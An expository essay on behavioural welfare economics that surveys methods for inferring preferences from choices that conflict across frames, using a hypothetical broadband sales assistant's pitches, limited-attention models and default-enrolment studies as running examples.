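Bernheim and Rangel point out that if we ask the user which of these choices to trust, the answer is another choice, made in a frame of its own. Adding it to the counted choices can't remove a conflict among the others. It resolves the conflict only if the analyst gives it priority over the choices it is about, and that priority needs a justification. If the justification is a further choice, giving that choice priority needs a justification too, and so on without end. The answers may also disagree with each other. A user might side with the price-first choice when a friend asks and with the pitch when the assistant asks.

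A person may choose one way in advance and another way on the day. Any choice they make between the two must also be made in advance, so it shares the standpoint of the advance choice and is not a neutral way to decide which one counts.

Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, add that the original bias can also affect such higher-level choices. If shiny wrappers make someone ignore everything else on the shelf, the thought of shiny wrappers may make that person choose the shop that uses them. Higher-level choices can also introduce new errors. Suppose someone can take a history test or a biology test, each with 100 questions and $1 per correct answer. They would get 80 right in history and 85 in biology, but they expect to get 70 and 95. They would therefore pay up to $25 to switch from history to biology, although switching would earn them only $5 more. Similarly,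 a user who overrates their resistance to sales talk may choose to keep hearing it.

### Misunderstanding as the ground for exclusion

In his 2016 paper, Bernheim bases the case for excluding choices entirely on misunderstanding. He separates direct judgments, about outcomes people value for their own sake, from indirect judgments, about the means to those outcomes. For example, a red box contains apples and a yellow box contains pears. A woman who has looked inside both misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, and takes it because she prefers bananas to apples. Had she looked again, she would have taken the red box, because she prefers apples to pears. Her mistake is in her belief about the box, not in her taste in fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has given good reasons to doubt some indirect judgments, but has never shown that direct judgments, such as how much someone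 likes pears, are mistaken.

Bernheim and Taubinsky formalise this by supposing that a person picks an action x from a menu X to maximise u(g(x)), where g gives the outcome of each action and u is how the person values outcomes. A critic could say that the person was wrong about X, was wrong about g, failed to find the maximum, or had the wrong u. Errors about X and g are misunderstandings. Bernheim and Taubinsky don't accept a "wrong" u as a mistake, and they doubt that analysts can often detect a failure to maximise without already knowing u.

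On their definition, a choice is a mistake if it meets two conditions:

- In some other situation, with a different menu or frame, the person would choose another of the available options over it.
- The person misunderstood the options or their outcomes in the first situation but not in the second.

A reversal alone isn't enough reason to discount a choice. Some studies have found that the weather when people decide affects choices with no immediate consequences, but Bernheim and Taubinsky know of no objective ground for saying that either rain or sunshine biases people. Misunderstanding isn't enough reason either, because people sometimes make the right choice for the wrong reason.

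Bernheim illustrates the diagnosis with two investments. One invests $10 at 6% a day, compounded for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. Their payoffs differ by only a few cents, so someone who would pay more for one than for the other is responding to the description. A short test on compound interest can show which valuation to trust, which the price gap alone can't. Someone who fails the test probably doesn't know what the first investment pays, so the analyst drops their valuation of it and keeps the other.

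Bernheim holds other economists to the same standard. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax, and treated purchases made under ordinary tags as mistakes. Bernheim objects that their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. The shoppers may still have forgotten it at the shelf, but that needs evidence. A comprehension test therefore has to measure what people have in mind as they choose, which may be less than they can recall when asked. Expressions of regret also need care, because "I wish I'd taken A" may only reflect a change of heart. A statement such as "I thought the price was fixed for two years" does identify an error.

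To test the pitch, an analyst could ask users just before they pay what C costs over the whole contract, whether A would have been fast enough for their usual streaming, and whether the operator earns a commission on C. If users who heard the pitch answer wrongly and users in the other two frames answer correctly, both conditions hold, the purchase of C is a mistake, and A and B dominate C. If users answer correctly in every frame, the analyst keeps the pitch and P* ranks none of the options. The analyst must test every frame, not only the one that looks suspicious. If the price-first page also leaves users wrong about speed, the analyst must exclude frame 1 too, which leaves only the speed-first frame and ranks B highest.

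Excluding a choice because the pitch was misleading doesn't imply that the product is bad for the user. Bernheim imagines a man who knows nothing about personal finance and saves nothing for retirement. Uninformative advertisements showing happy retirees on cruise ships would get him to save 10% of his income. Both choices rest on misunderstanding, so neither counts. After a session with a neutral adviser, he understands the consequences and saves 8%. If he could choose only between saving nothing and saving 10%, he would choose 10%, so the advertisements moved him in the right direction. Similarly, a broadband user who understood all three plans might choose C for the television, in which case the operator recommended the right plan with a bad argument.

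### Can a pitch be manipulative before anyone knows what is good for the user?

A critic might call the pitch manipulative because it steers users to a worse plan, and call C the worse plan because users take it only when manipulated. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe this as a circularity trap, in which someone defines a biased choice as one that departs from true preferences and then infers true preferences from the unbiased choices. An operator could fairly reply that the critic has assumed the conclusion.

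The best reply is that an analyst can measure misunderstanding without deciding which television package suits the household. The analyst can ask the user for the total cost of C and check whether the answer is right.

The analyst still has to choose the questions, which requires knowing which facts matter to the user. A user who is wrong about the colour of the router has misunderstood something about C, but nobody would discard the purchase for that. Bernheim accepts some reliance on what people say they care about, reasoning that the analyst needs to learn only whether they care about something, not how much. That seems workable for price and speed. The commission is a harder case because it doesn't change the plan and affects only how much the user should trust the advice.

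The reply also does not cover pitches that work without misleading anyone. Suppose the user answers every question correctly and buys C because the assistant dwelt on watching films on Friday nights. In 2008 Bernheim and Rangel suggested excluding situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", but the later criterion covers only confusion. Bernheim thinks that people often work out what they want only when they have to choose, and that the setting can affect how they weigh their concerns. On that view the purchase of C counts as much as the earlier refusals, and P* leaves C unranked against both A and B. Many people would still call the pitch manipulative. To exclude the purchase, they need an objection to the method of persuasion that would hold even if C were the right plan.

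The two-part definition also depends on finding a situation in which the person understands the options. Bernheim and Taubinsky give the example of a man who likes oranges best, then bananas, then apples, but mistakes apples for oranges wherever he shops. He therefore consistently chooses apples over bananas. The broadband user could be similarly mistaken even with the pitch excluded. If the price-first and speed-first pages both leave the user unaware that C would replace a £20 sports subscription, the user ranks C last in both frames, and both rankings may be wrong.

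## When agreement across frames reveals welfare and when it repeats a mistake

With the pitch excluded, users rank C last of the three plans in both the price-first and speed-first frames, but they may be making the same mistake in both. An analyst who treats agreement as evidence of welfare needs a reason to think that users compare the plans correctly in at least one frame.

### One accurate frame is enough

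Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, state the condition formally. They make three core assumptions about a person who chooses in several frames:

- The person has a true ranking of the options, complete and transitive, which determines what they should choose.
- Within any one frame, the person's choices follow a complete and transitive ranking, so only a change of frame can produce a contradiction.
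- In at least one frame in the set, the ranking behind the person's choices is the true one.

Naik and Reck call a frame "normative" when the choices people make in it match what is better for them. "Accurate" is a plainer name for such a frame.

By their lemma, if the person ranks x at least as high as y in every frame, then x is at least as good as y. This holds because one of those frames is the accurate one, where the person's ranking is the true ranking.

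The proof doesn't depend on how many frames there are or how much they differ. When all the frames agree about a pair, they are either all right or all wrong about it, so assuming that one is right amounts to assuming the conclusion for that pair. The lemma is still useful because the analyst doesn't have to know which frame is accurate. Someone who is confident that either the price-first or the speed-first frame is accurate can conclude that C is the worst plan without knowing which.

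The lemma also shows that excluding frames is risky. Dropping a frame can add rankings to P*, but it may remove the only accurate frame. If the user thought properly about television only during the pitch, both rankings that appear when the analyst drops the pitch are wrong.

Naik and Reck argue that everyone who uses choices to measure welfare assumes, openly or not, that some frame is accurate. In the sales-tax study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, that frame is the price tag that includes the tax. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, describes a line of experiments that likewise use choices in a transparent setting to correct choices in a less transparent one. But a tag that includes the tax corrects only one error, so a shopper who overrates the product will overrate it under either tag.

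Bernheim and Rangel would dispute the earlier assumption that a true ranking exists. Many psychologists think that people construct their preferences as they choose. If so, agreement across frames can't be evidence of a ranking that existed before they chose, and P* is better understood as a rule for deferring to people's choices. Naik and Reck reply that a frame is something that affects choices but not well-being, so it is hard to define one without some notion of what is truly better for the person.

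### Choosing among the options one notices

A person can have a perfectly stable ranking and still choose badly because they haven't noticed everything on the menu. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, model this kind of limited attention. From a menu S, the person notices a subset Γ(S) and picks the best option in it. If Γ(S) could be any subset at all, choices would reveal nothing, since the person might have noticed only the option they took. The model therefore adds one restriction:

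if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without x).

In words, taking away an option that the person hadn't noticed doesn't change what they notice. Masatlioglu and colleagues call a Γ that obeys this rule an "attention filter". The rule fits people who don't know they are missing anything, as well as people who look only at the three cheapest suppliers or the first page of search results.

With this restriction, some choices do reveal preferences. Suppose a person picks x from a menu but picks something else when y is removed. Removing y must have changed what the person noticed, so they had noticed y and chose x because they preferred it. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under the model, choices reveal only these preferences and those that follow from them by transitivity.

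They then give an example in which these inferences contradict P*. A supermarket customer prefers t to x, x to z, and z to y, but visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The shop puts y and z there whenever they are in stock. The boxes of x and y are too big to share an aisle. Product t goes in the first aisle only if there is room left after all the other products are placed.

| In stock | In the first aisle | Choice |
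|---|---|---|
| x, y | y | y |
| x, y, z, t | y, z | z |
| x, z, t | x, z | x |
| x, t | x, t | t |

When y is in stock, the customer never sees x and so never buys it. If only x and y are in stock, they buy y. Under P*, y therefore dominates x, although the customer prefers x.

The attention-filter method recovers the correct order. When y sells out of the full range, the customer switches from z to x, so they prefer z to y. When z sells out as well, they switch from x to t, so they prefer x to z. They therefore prefer x to y.

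### A plan that the assistant keeps out of sight

The supermarket example requires bulky boxes and a peculiar stocking rule, but an assistant can produce the same result with only a rule about which plans to show. Suppose a different broadband user truly prefers plan A to B and B to C, and considers only the plans in the assistant's answer. The table compares two rules the assistant might follow.

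| Plans on the menu | Shown if the assistant always hides A | Choice | Shown if it hides A only when C is available | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | B | A, B | A |
| A, C | C | C | C | C |
| B, C | B, C | B | B, C | B |
| A, B, C | B, C | B | B, C | B |

Under the first rule, the user never takes A when another plan is available, so B and C both dominate A, the user's favourite. Testing more frames doesn't help if the rule holds in all of them. The user still overlooks A whether the assistant leads with price, leads with speed or makes a pitch.

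These choices also look perfectly rational, since they fit a person who notices everything and ranks B first, then C, then A. The user follows a single ranking within each frame, as Naik and Reck assume, but no frame is accurate. The attention-filter method reveals no preferences here either, because removing an option that the user didn't choose never changes the choice. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that the method reveals no preferences whenever choices satisfy the weak axiom, since the person may have noticed only the option they chose.

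Under the second rule, P* still ranks C above A, but the user now chooses inconsistently, taking A from {A, B} and B from {A, B, C}. Under the limited-attention model, the user must have noticed C and preferred B to it, because removing C changed the choice. The model doesn't reveal where A ranks, so an analyst who switches to it from P* drops the false ranking of C above A but can't replace it with the true one. If the assistant always hides A, the user's choices provide even less evidence than if it hides A only some of the time.

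### How much can an analyst learn if attention is limited?

The attention-filter model is hard to refute, which limits how much it can teach us. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, note that it can explain any pattern of choices among three options, and 324 of 864 patterns among four. A user's choices among three broadband plans in one frame therefore cannot refute it.

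The same behaviour can also have many explanations. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) find eleven combinations of a preference and an attention filter that fit the choices in Bernheim and Rangel's example of a non-transitive P*, where the person picks a from {a, b}, b from {b, c}, c from {a, c} and a from all three. All eleven rank a above b, as P* does, but they differ on where c ranks. P* ranks c below b, yet c may even be the person's favourite, if they overlook it in {b, c} and in the full menu.

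To narrow the possibilities, Akgün and Gerasimou keep only the explanations in which people notice as much as possible. In their experimental data, this often rules out thousands of explanations when there are four options and hundreds of thousands when there are five. This restriction is sensible for a person in a laboratory with a handful of options on the screen. But with the assistant that always hides A, it would favour the explanation in which the user looked at A and rejected it.

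*Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2023) measures how much the original model reveals in an experiment with 45 possible comparisons per person. The model revealed no preferences for 63% of the subjects, and the average was about one comparison per person. Freer and Nosratabadi then assumed that people notice at least two options on every menu. This revealed at least five comparisons for everyone and nine on average, about a third of what full attention would have revealed. Fewer than 1% of the subjects who passed the original test failed the stricter one, so the extra assumption hardly worsened the fit. But it would mislead an analyst about the hidden plan. The user who takes B from {A, B} has seen only B, and the analyst would conclude that they had compared the two.

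Patel can infer more about welfare because he assumes more about what people overlook. In his model, everyone has the same preferences, but each person notices a product only if its price is below a personal threshold. Suppose everyone would pay up to £40 for a plan, and 60% buy it at £30. Under a standard analysis, the other 40% value the plan at less than £30. In Patel's model, they value it as much as the buyers do but haven't noticed it. An analyst can find the £40 by raising the price until nobody buys, provided that at every price some people notice the plan. Patel proves that his model fits any choice data that a standard model without income effects can explain, and that the standard model gives lower estimates of the harm from price rises. Two analysts with the same data can therefore disagree about welfare if they make different assumptions about attention.

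Some welfare questions can be answered without knowing which options people consider. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, ask how much money would compensate people for a change in prices. They prove that demand at the relevant prices and incomes is enough to answer this, as long as each person keeps considering the same options. A user who never considers A loses nothing when A's price rises, even if they would have liked A. If people stop considering products as prices rise, the same formula can understate their losses. The analyst then needs a limit on how many people stop considering products to put an upper bound on the losses.

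That result would help a regulator who wanted to know the effect of a tax on broadband. It is less useful for judging the assistant, because the calculation holds fixed which options the user considers, and the user's complaint is that the assistant kept them from considering A.

### An impulse that is present in every frame

A user who sees every plan can still make the same mistake in every frame. Goldin and Reck rely on what they call the consistency principle, that someone who makes the same choice in every frame is choosing what they prefer. They warn that it fails when another bias affects the choice in every frame. Suppose a user's films keep freezing because of an old router, but they blame slow broadband. The user takes plan B over plan A whether the page leads with price or speed, because neither version mentions the router.

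Impulses can have the same effect, even in people who know about them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side who views a feed one item at a time. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side, and takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side wants to continue with probability q. But with probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

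The reflective side wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, which add no value and cost W each. On average, then,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If welfare would be negative, the user foresees this and stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the feed harder to leave has the following effect:

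| p | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

Past 5/6 the user quits altogether, so viewing rises steadily and then suddenly stops. Suppose the platform instead keeps p at 0 and raises q to 0.9, so the feed holds the reflective side's interest for longer. Average viewing is again 10 items, but welfare is 10. A platform that looks only at average session length can't distinguish these cases. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform sincerely wants to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't depend on bad motives.

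P* can go wrong in the same way. Right after an item that appeals to the impulsive side, the user continues no matter how the platform arranges the page. If the analyst counts only those moments, P* ranks continuing above stopping. Also counting the decision to open the app, which the reflective side makes, shows only that a visit is better than no visit. The user opens the app at both p = 0 and p = 0.75, although welfare falls from 5 to 2.

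More engagement can also mean more welfare. Suppose items that are harder to leave are also somewhat better, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then increases viewing from 5 items to 6 and welfare from 5 to 6. Beyond that point welfare falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is close to maximising welfare if all content has roughly the same value and none appeals very strongly to the user's impulsive side.

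All these welfare figures depend on treating the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this and don't derive it from the user's behavior. Someone who thinks impulsive enjoyment also counts toward welfare would estimate a smaller welfare loss from the extra items.

### Can users correct the algorithm themselves?

Users might protect themselves by refusing content they will later regret, so that the algorithm learns to offer something else. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a user's reflective side decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and their impulsive side decides for how long. The algorithm chooses between two kinds of item to maximise engagement. Item a holds people's attention for longer, but item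 b is more rewarding for this user. When enough other users really prefer a, the algorithm recommends it by default.

A user who always accepts a gets its reward, r(a), at every step. One who refuses gets nothing now and the larger reward r(b) from the next step on. If γ is the weight that the user puts on the next step relative to the present one, refusing is worthwhile when

γ·r(b)/(1 − γ) > r(a)/(1 − γ), or γ > r(a)/r(b).

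Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the user takes into account. The horizon must exceed r(b)/(r(b) − r(a)). If b is worth 10 and a is worth 8, the user must look more than 5 steps ahead. If a is worth 9.5, the threshold is 20. Users who don't look that far accept a every time, so the algorithm keeps recommending it.

Steering is easier when users can signal disinterest with little effort, such as an extra click. In the case where a is worth 8, if a also holds attention twice as long as b and clicking a button reduces the user's utility by 1, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. These results assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how users behave, which probably makes steering look easier than it is.

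In this model, neither accepting nor refusing an item is a reliable sign of preference. The short-sighted user accepts a in every session, but only because a is better than nothing and the algorithm never offers b. The far-sighted user turns down a, which is worth 8, and gets nothing at that step. An analyst who inferred preference from that refusal would conclude that the user prefers nothing to a, when the user is giving up a to influence later recommendations.

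### Excluding choices made without attention or understanding

Bernheim and Rangel can answer the supermarket example by excluding the misleading choices. A customer who takes y from the first aisle doesn't know that x is for sale, so the choice is no evidence about x. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that Bernheim and Rangel allowed for this in 2007, when they wrote that a welfare analysis should account for a person's mistaken beliefs about what is available. Naik and Reck describe a similar approach of counting only the situations in which people understand and consider all of their options.

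Excluding the choices removes the false ranking but leaves no counted situation that contains both x and y, because the customer never sees them together. P* then holds trivially in both directions, since the customer never chooses either one over the other in a counted situation. To meet Bernheim and Rangel's condition that every menu appears in some counted situation, the analyst would have to offer the customer x and y together, or predict what the customer would do if offered both.

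The analyst also needs evidence about what people noticed. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye-tracking, brain imaging and the tracking systems of online shops. For an assistant, the simplest evidence is a record of what it displayed. A user can't have noticed A in an answer that didn't include it, though they may have seen it elsewhere. Even when the answer did include A, the record doesn't prove that the user read that far. To check for false beliefs, the analyst can use a comprehension test of the kind Bernheim proposes, with a question about the router.

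Impulses are harder to deal with, because the person who keeps scrolling may know that they can stop and will regret it if they don't. Bernheim's criterion of misunderstanding then gives no reason to exclude the choice. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they wanted to stay. In the numerical example, a user who wanted 5 items and viewed 6 stayed for one extra, which implies that p is 0.5. But the answer comes from the user's reflective side, so using it to correct their behaviour already assumes that this side should decide. Surveys also produce far less data than usage logs. And a platform shouldn't simply try to minimise regretted time, because regretted time would be zero if users never visited.

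Naik and Reck prefer not to exclude choices in advance, because they want to analyse such judgments within their model. They would rather add a cost of paying attention. A user who ignores a third plan because comparing plans is tedious has avoided a real cost, and the analyst must decide whether that cost should count towards welfare. Naik and Reck leave this addition to future work because the cost would depend on the menu, and they aren't sure how that would affect the rest of the theory.

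As the analyst gathers more of this evidence, agreement across frames matters less. If tests show that the user notices and understands every plan when speed comes first, the analyst can take the ranking from that frame and ignore the others. Agreement is most useful when the analyst has good reason to think that one of the frames is accurate but can't tell which. Suppose the price-first page is clear about cost and vague about speed, and the speed-first page is the reverse. An analyst who doesn't know whether cost or speed matters to this user can still accept that C is the worst plan, because the user ranks it last on both pages. The argument fails if the user cares mainly about the sports subscription and neither page mentions it.

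## What to infer when choices conflict

The broadband user ranks C last in both the price-first and speed-first frames but still has to pick between A and B. P* doesn't rank that pair, and more choices from the same two frames won't help. To recommend either plan, an analyst has to add an assumption that the user's choices can't confirm. It might be about how closely this user resembles other people, how the frames distort choices, what the user knew in each frame, or how much each frame should count.

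### Learning from people who resist the frame

Some people would choose the same option whichever frame they saw. Goldin and Reck use these consistent choosers to learn about a whole population, even when each person appears in the data only once. For a choice between two options in two frames, they make four assumptions:

- Frame separability: the frame doesn't affect which option a person prefers.
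- Frame exogeneity: the people who see one frame are like the people who see the other. Random assignment ensures this.
- The consistency principle, as before: people who choose the same option in both frames prefer it.
- Frame monotonicity: if the frame affects people's choices, it pushes all of them in the same direction.

In their privacy example, 40% of customers consent to the use of their data under opt-in and 65% under opt-out. Opt-out pushes customers towards consent, so by monotonicity anyone who consents under opt-in would also consent under opt-out. This means 40% would consent either way. Likewise, the 35% who refuse under opt-out would also refuse under opt-in. These two groups make up the 75% of customers who choose consistently, and 40/75, or about 53%, of them prefer to consent.

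In general, let Y₀ be the share who choose an option in the frame that discourages it, and Y₁ the share who choose it in the frame that encourages it. Then

share of people who are consistent = Y₀ + 1 − Y₁

share of consistent people who prefer the option = Y₀/(Y₀ + 1 − Y₁).

The remaining 25% of customers follow the default, and these calculations don't show what they want. The share of all customers who prefer consent is therefore between 40%, if none of the default-followers want to share data, and 65%, if all of them do.

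These bounds are the two shares that the company observed. If monotonicity fails, the true share may lie outside them. Suppose some customers are contrarians who choose against the default, consenting under opt-in and refusing under opt-out. The calculation wrongly counts them as consistent choosers. As many as 35% of customers could be contrarians, and the share who prefer consent could then be anything from 5% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that, without monotonicity, most people could choose one option in both frames even though most prefer the other.

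### What do people who follow the default want?

If customers who follow the default had the same preferences as everyone else, the 53% would apply to the whole population. Goldin and Reck give two reasons to doubt this. Education might make people both less willing to share data and less likely to follow a default. An analyst can deal with that by comparing customers with the same education. People might also resist a default only when they care enough about the decision. A customer who would hate to share data would then opt out, while one who mildly dislikes the idea would keep the default. Comparing similar customers removes this problem only if the company's records also show how much the decision matters to each of them.

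Another approach is to change how easily the frame sways people without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck call anything that does this, such as a simpler form or more time to decide, a "decision quality instrument". In their hypothetical example, such a change raises consent under opt-in from 40% to 45%, and refusal under opt-out from 35% to 50%. The share of customers who choose consistently therefore rises from 75% to 95%. Of the 20% who became consistent, a quarter prefer to consent, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start. The bounds on the share of all customers who prefer to consent narrow to 45% and 50%.

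### Employees and a pension default

Goldin and Reck apply the method to new employees at a large American health care and insurance firm. In April 1998 the firm began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Enrolment was 49.1% under the old opt-in policy and 85.9% under the new one. By the formulas above, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to enrol.

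How many of all the employees preferred to enrol depends on what one assumes about the rest:

| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| Contrarians may exist | 35.0% to 100% |
| No contrarians | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| No contrarians, and consistent employees are at least as likely as others to prefer enrolment | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| No contrarians, and employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences whether or not they are consistent | 75.0% |
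| No contrarians, and within each such group, employees follow the default when little is at stake for them | 69.2% |

The third row has some support in the data. In groups where more employees were consistent, more of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. With other characteristics held constant, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. The last two rows rest on different accounts of why people follow defaults, and both imply that a clear majority wanted the pension. But they differ more about employees whose choices the default changed. The first account implies that 70.9% of these employees preferred to enrol, and the second implies 56.1%.

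Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, the estimates suggest that most preferred not to enrol. This could be due to impatience, which would affect their choices under either policy and so violate the consistency principle. Not enrolling could also have been sensible, because employees who left within two years lost the employer's contributions. Goldin and Reck found that the groups least inclined to enrol were also the most likely to have left by then, which they take as reassuring. But impatient people may also change jobs more often, so the finding is only partly reassuring.

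The method relies on the judgment that other people's consistent choices can be used to infer what someone wants when their own choices conflict. The broadband user chooses inconsistently between A and B, so any conclusion about them has to come from users who choose consistently. Someone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no preference worth respecting would reject this step and stop at the 77.7%. Even for someone who accepts it, the step shows only what most people like the user want, which may be wrong for this user.

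An assistant could also violate the exogeneity assumption by choosing each user's frame based on that user's predicted response. Users who saw different frames would then differ in other ways too.

### Working backwards from a model of the mistake

Rubinstein and Salant propose a way to infer one person's preferences from conflicting choices. The analyst assumes a process by which preferences and frames produce choices, then keeps every preference that could have produced the observed choices. Benkert and Netzer (2015) build on this idea in *Informational Requirements of Nudging* to ask when an analyst can learn enough to pick the best frame. They describe the process with a distortion function, d(≽, f), which takes the person's true ranking of the options, ≽, and a frame, f, and returns the ranking that the person's choices appear to follow in that frame. The analyst observes this apparent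 ranking and works backwards to the true one.

In one of their examples, a search engine displays four products, a, b, c and d, with two on the first results page and two on the second. Some may be out of stock. If anything on the first page is available, the shopper takes the best available product there and never opens the second page. Otherwise, the shopper takes the best available product on the second. The frame is the pair of products on the first page. The shopper's true ranking, which the analyst doesn't know, is c, a, b, d.

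Suppose the first page shows a and b, and the second shows c and d. As different products go out of stock, the shopper always chooses the first available product in the order a, b, c, d. The analyst can't conclude that the shopper prefers b to c, because b's place on the first page would explain that choice. But page order can't explain why the shopper chooses a over b or c over d, since the products in each pair share a page. Six of the 24 possible rankings place a above b and c above d.

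Next, the first page shows a and d. Now the choices follow the order a, d, c, b, so the analyst learns that the shopper prefers a to d and c to b. Only four rankings fit the choices from both frames:

- a, c, b, d
- a, c, d, b
- c, a, b, d
- c, a, d, b

All four rankings put a and c in the top two places, so the best first page shows a and c. The analyst still doesn't know whether the shopper prefers a to c, or b to d. But with this first page, the products in each pair appear side by side, so the shopper will choose between them without help.

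P* would mislead the analyst here, as it did with the supermarket customer. Product a was on the first page both times and c was on the second, so a dominates c, although the shopper prefers c. An analyst who knows how the shopper searches can allow for this.

In this search model, two or three well-chosen frames are always enough to find the best first page, however many products there are. Other models can require far more frames. Benkert and Netzer prove that if the true ranking of m options can be learned at all, the analyst needs at most m! − 1 frames to find the best one, and that some models require that many. The limit is 23 frames with four options and 119 with five.

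### When no amount of data can rank the frames

Suppose the same shopper sees all four products in a single list and stops at the first one that is good enough, which is called satisficing. The top two products, c and a, are good enough. If neither is in stock, the shopper goes back and takes the better of the others.

The shopper takes whichever of a and c comes first in the list. A shopper who preferred a to c would make the same choices under every order as one who preferred c to a. The analyst can therefore learn that a and c are the top two, but never which of them is better. The analyst needs to know which is better to order the list, because the order determines which one the shopper takes.

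Benkert and Netzer call the underlying property "frame cancellation":

d(d(≽, f₁), f₂) = d(≽, f₂).

A second shopper might truly have the ranking that the first shopper appears to follow in frame f₁. Under frame cancellation, the two would behave identically in every frame, so the analyst could not use any data to tell them apart. But f₁ would cause the second shopper no mistakes. The same reasoning applies to every frame, so any frame might be the ideal one for the person under study, and the analyst can never show that another would be better.

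Defaults have the same property if a person always keeps them, because the person's choices then depend only on the default. Goldin and Reck can make progress with defaults because some people in their data resist them.

The search pages are different because they distort only comparisons between products on different pages. Every first page leaves some comparisons intact, and changing the page reveals others. Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data will identify the best frame if and only if enough data would identify the person's true ranking. The analyst may still find the best frame before identifying that ranking, as in the search example.

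The analyst therefore has to know why a shopper stopped at the first page. A shopper who was satisfied and one who never looked further may both buy from the top of the results, but only the second shopper's choices can show how to improve them. Benkert and Netzer suggest using eye-tracking or browsing records to tell which model applies.

They also show what happens if the analyst can't decide between two models. For plans A and B, the price-first frame might be accurate under one model while the speed-first frame reverses the user's true ranking, which would mean the user prefers A. Under the other model, the frames' roles might be switched, which would mean the user prefers B. Both models fit the user's choices perfectly, so an analyst who considers both possible still can't tell which plan the user prefers.

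Choosing a model also involves a value judgment about what counts as a mistake. Benkert and Netzer count it as a mistake when the satisficing shopper takes a and misses c, and so give no weight to the effort saved by stopping early.

### Estimating the boost from a recommendation

The broadband assistant's pitch for C is easier to model than the order of a list, because a recommendation clearly favors a particular option. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, study frames that single out some options, such as a recommendation or a "best-seller" banner. In their model, an option x is worth u(x) to a person without a recommendation and u(x) + v(x) with one, where v(x) is never negative. The person chooses the option with the highest total.

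Some behaviour would refute this model. Suppose a user picks plan A when the assistant recommends plan B. A has then beaten B despite the boost B gets from the recommendation, and has also beaten plan C, which gets no boost. A should therefore still win if the assistant stops recommending B. If the user switches to C instead, no values of u and v can explain both choices.

The model can also fail for a population whose members have different utilities and boosts. In Cheung and Masatlioglu's example, 70% of people choose a when there are no recommendations, 45% do when either b or c alone is recommended, and 10% do when both are. Fixed personal boosts can't explain these choices, even though the recommendations appear simply to draw people away from a. Under the model, anyone who leaves a when both are recommended would also leave it when at least one of them is recommended alone. Recommending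 either one alone draws away 25% of the population, so recommending both can draw away at most 50%. At least 20% should therefore still choose a, but only 10% do.

Data can pass the test without revealing who was influenced. Suppose there are only two products, a and b, and the share choosing a is 60% with no recommendation, 70% if only a is recommended, 10% if only b is, and 40% if both are. In every explanation that fits the model, 10% of people always choose a and 30% always choose b. But the share who choose a unless b alone is recommended could be from 20% to 30%.

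To get a single estimate, Cheung and Masatlioglu add a stronger assumption about the population. Each option has a weight, a recommendation adds to it, and the option's share of choices is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. If p₀ is an option's share with no recommendations and p₁ is its share when it alone is recommended, then scaling the unboosted weights to add up to 1 gives

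u = p₀

v = p₁(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁) − p₀.

Suppose 50% of broadband users choose A, 40% choose B and 10% choose C when the assistant recommends nothing. When it recommends C, C's share rises to 40%. Then v is 0.4 × 0.9/0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5, so the recommendation adds five times C's original weight. A and B should fall to about 33% and 27%, because recommending C must leave the odds between them at five to four. If the television package appeals mainly to people who would otherwise buy B, this prediction will fail and the estimate can't be trusted.

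Even a reliable estimate measures only how strongly the recommendation moves people, not whether the 30% of users who switched to C were better off. An analyst who subtracts the boost and treats u as the measure of welfare assumes that people choose better without the recommendation. That assumption fails if part of the boost reflects useful information about the plans. The analyst also needs to observe what people choose without a recommendation, which is difficult if the assistant always makes one.

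### Ranking frames by the information they convey

An analyst who knows the facts about the options can check whether a frame helps people respond to those facts. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) uses this check to rank frames without deciding in advance what people should prefer.

Their main example is a choice between two health plans. The Value plan has low premiums, and the Premium plan has a low deductible, which is the amount that patients pay before the insurance does. The Value plan is more cost-effective whatever happens to the person's health. About half the time, the Premium plan also gives better access to doctors. The insurer can describe the deductibles in the normal way or in plain language. The figures are invented:

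| Description | Choose Value when access to doctors is the same | Choose Value when Premium has better access |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80% | 20% |
| Plain language | 90% | 70% |

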